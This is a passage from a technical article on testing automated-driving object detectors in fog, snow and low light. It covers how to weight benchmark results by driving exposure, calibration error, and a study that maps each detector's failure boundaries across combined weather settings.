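Detector A beats detector B by 8 points on the benchmark but trails it by 5 in the operational design domain (ODD). The benchmark also overstates how often both detectors miss objects. B would still miss fewer objects than A if the average covered only the 15% of the ODD without clear weather, so its lead doesn't depend on clear weather alone.

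Measured figures show how large the gap can be. For Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, Michaelis and colleagues report an AP of 36.4 on clear images and 12.2 as the average over corruptions. Suppose a vehicle drives in clear air 95% of the time, in fog with a visibility of 600 m for 3%, 300 m for 1.5% and 150 m for 0.5%. Weighting their results for each fog density accordingly gives an average AP of 36.0, almost the clear-weather figure. (This averages the separate APs instead of pooling the images.)

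That result also shows a weakness of weighting by exposure alone. The densest fog cuts AP nearly in half but lowers the weighted average by only 0.09 points, so a detector that failed completely in such fog would still score well. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare condition may need far more weight than its share of driving time. The simplest safeguard is to set a minimum requirement for every condition in the ODD and report the weighted average alongside it.

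D-ECE averages over reported boxes, and detectors report fewer boxes in bad conditions, so a pooled D-ECE gives those conditions less weight than their share of driving time. If fog takes up 10% of driving time and a detector returns two boxes per image there and six elsewhere, fog contributes only 3.6% of the boxes. If D-ECE is 20 points in fog and 5 in clear weather, and confidence differs from precision in the same direction in both, the pooled error is about 5.5 points. Weighting the two errors by driving time gives 6.5 points, which is still far below the error in fog.

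The standards don't supply the weights. BSI's taxonomy treats all attributes as equally important and gives no frequencies, so developers have to estimate the frequencies for their own routes, for example from weather records and vehicle logs. BSI warns that developers need to interpret ordinary weather reports before applying them to a vehicle, because local conditions vary widely.

### What a better test would contain

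A better synthetic test would vary several conditions together on the same labelled scenes. Li and colleagues (2026) do this with KITTI's 7,481 labelled training images, keeping the vehicle labels unchanged. They vary fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels, and combine up to three at once. They exclude combinations of rain with falling snow, which leaves 4,201 settings.

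These edits are more realistic than the common corruptions in several ways. The program estimates depth for each image, so fog thickens with distance, and the fog levels correspond to visibilities from about 400 m down to 50 m. It edits values proportional to the amount of light rather than the finished image. It can also make the road look wet.

Li and colleagues then set a minimum F1 score of 0.65 and checked where three detectors met it. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals twice the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The fourth column is for low light at its maximum and a fog visibility of about 100 m.

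| Detector | F1, clear | Settings that meet the requirement | F1, fog and low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 (72%) | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 (54%) | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 (12%) | 0.667 |

One detector's performance in fog and darkness is a poor guide to another's. YOLO11s is the best detector on clear images and meets the requirement in the most settings, but it is the only one that fails in this combination of fog and low light. It fails by a small margin, but a broader check confirms that the detectors respond differently. When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict whether another would meet the requirement, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own results. After they adjusted for the overall difference in level between detectors, 12.3% were still wrong.

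Testing thousands of settings takes a lot of resources, so the method chooses each new setting by how much it should reduce uncertainty about where the detector fails. For combinations of three conditions, it needed an average of 69 of the 729 possible tests to locate the failure boundary accurately enough. Predicting the boundary for a new view on a known route was harder. The predictions were right for 78% of the weather settings with no tests on the new view, and for 82% after four tests.

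The five conditions don't include glare or drops on the lens. The method also ignores vehicles less than 25 pixels tall, which excludes many of the distant ones that fog hides first. The percentages in the table are shares of settings, so converting them to shares of driving time would require weighting each setting by how much driving happens in it.

Controlled pairs can also show which kind of error the weather causes. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detectors, renders identical scenes in clear and bad weather. On average across several YOLO models, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. D-ECE ignores missed objects, so it would reflect little of this increase in errors.

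Real images are needed to check such results. ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a view of the same place in normal conditions, which separates the effect of weather from that of location better than switching datasets does. Li and colleagues also point to CATS-V2V, a dataset with ten drives at each of ten locations in varying weather and light, all aligned to the same detailed map. Repeated drives could show how long errors persist, but traffic differs between drives, so the pairs match less exactly than rendered ones. A test could use renderings to cover many combinations and repeated drives to check a sample of them.

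Measuring calibration would require recording more than F1. Li and colleagues ran each detector at a single threshold of 0.25 and counted hits, false alarms and misses. The same runs also produce a confidence score for every box. Saving those scores would let researchers compare confidence with precision in all 4,201 settings, with almost no extra computation.
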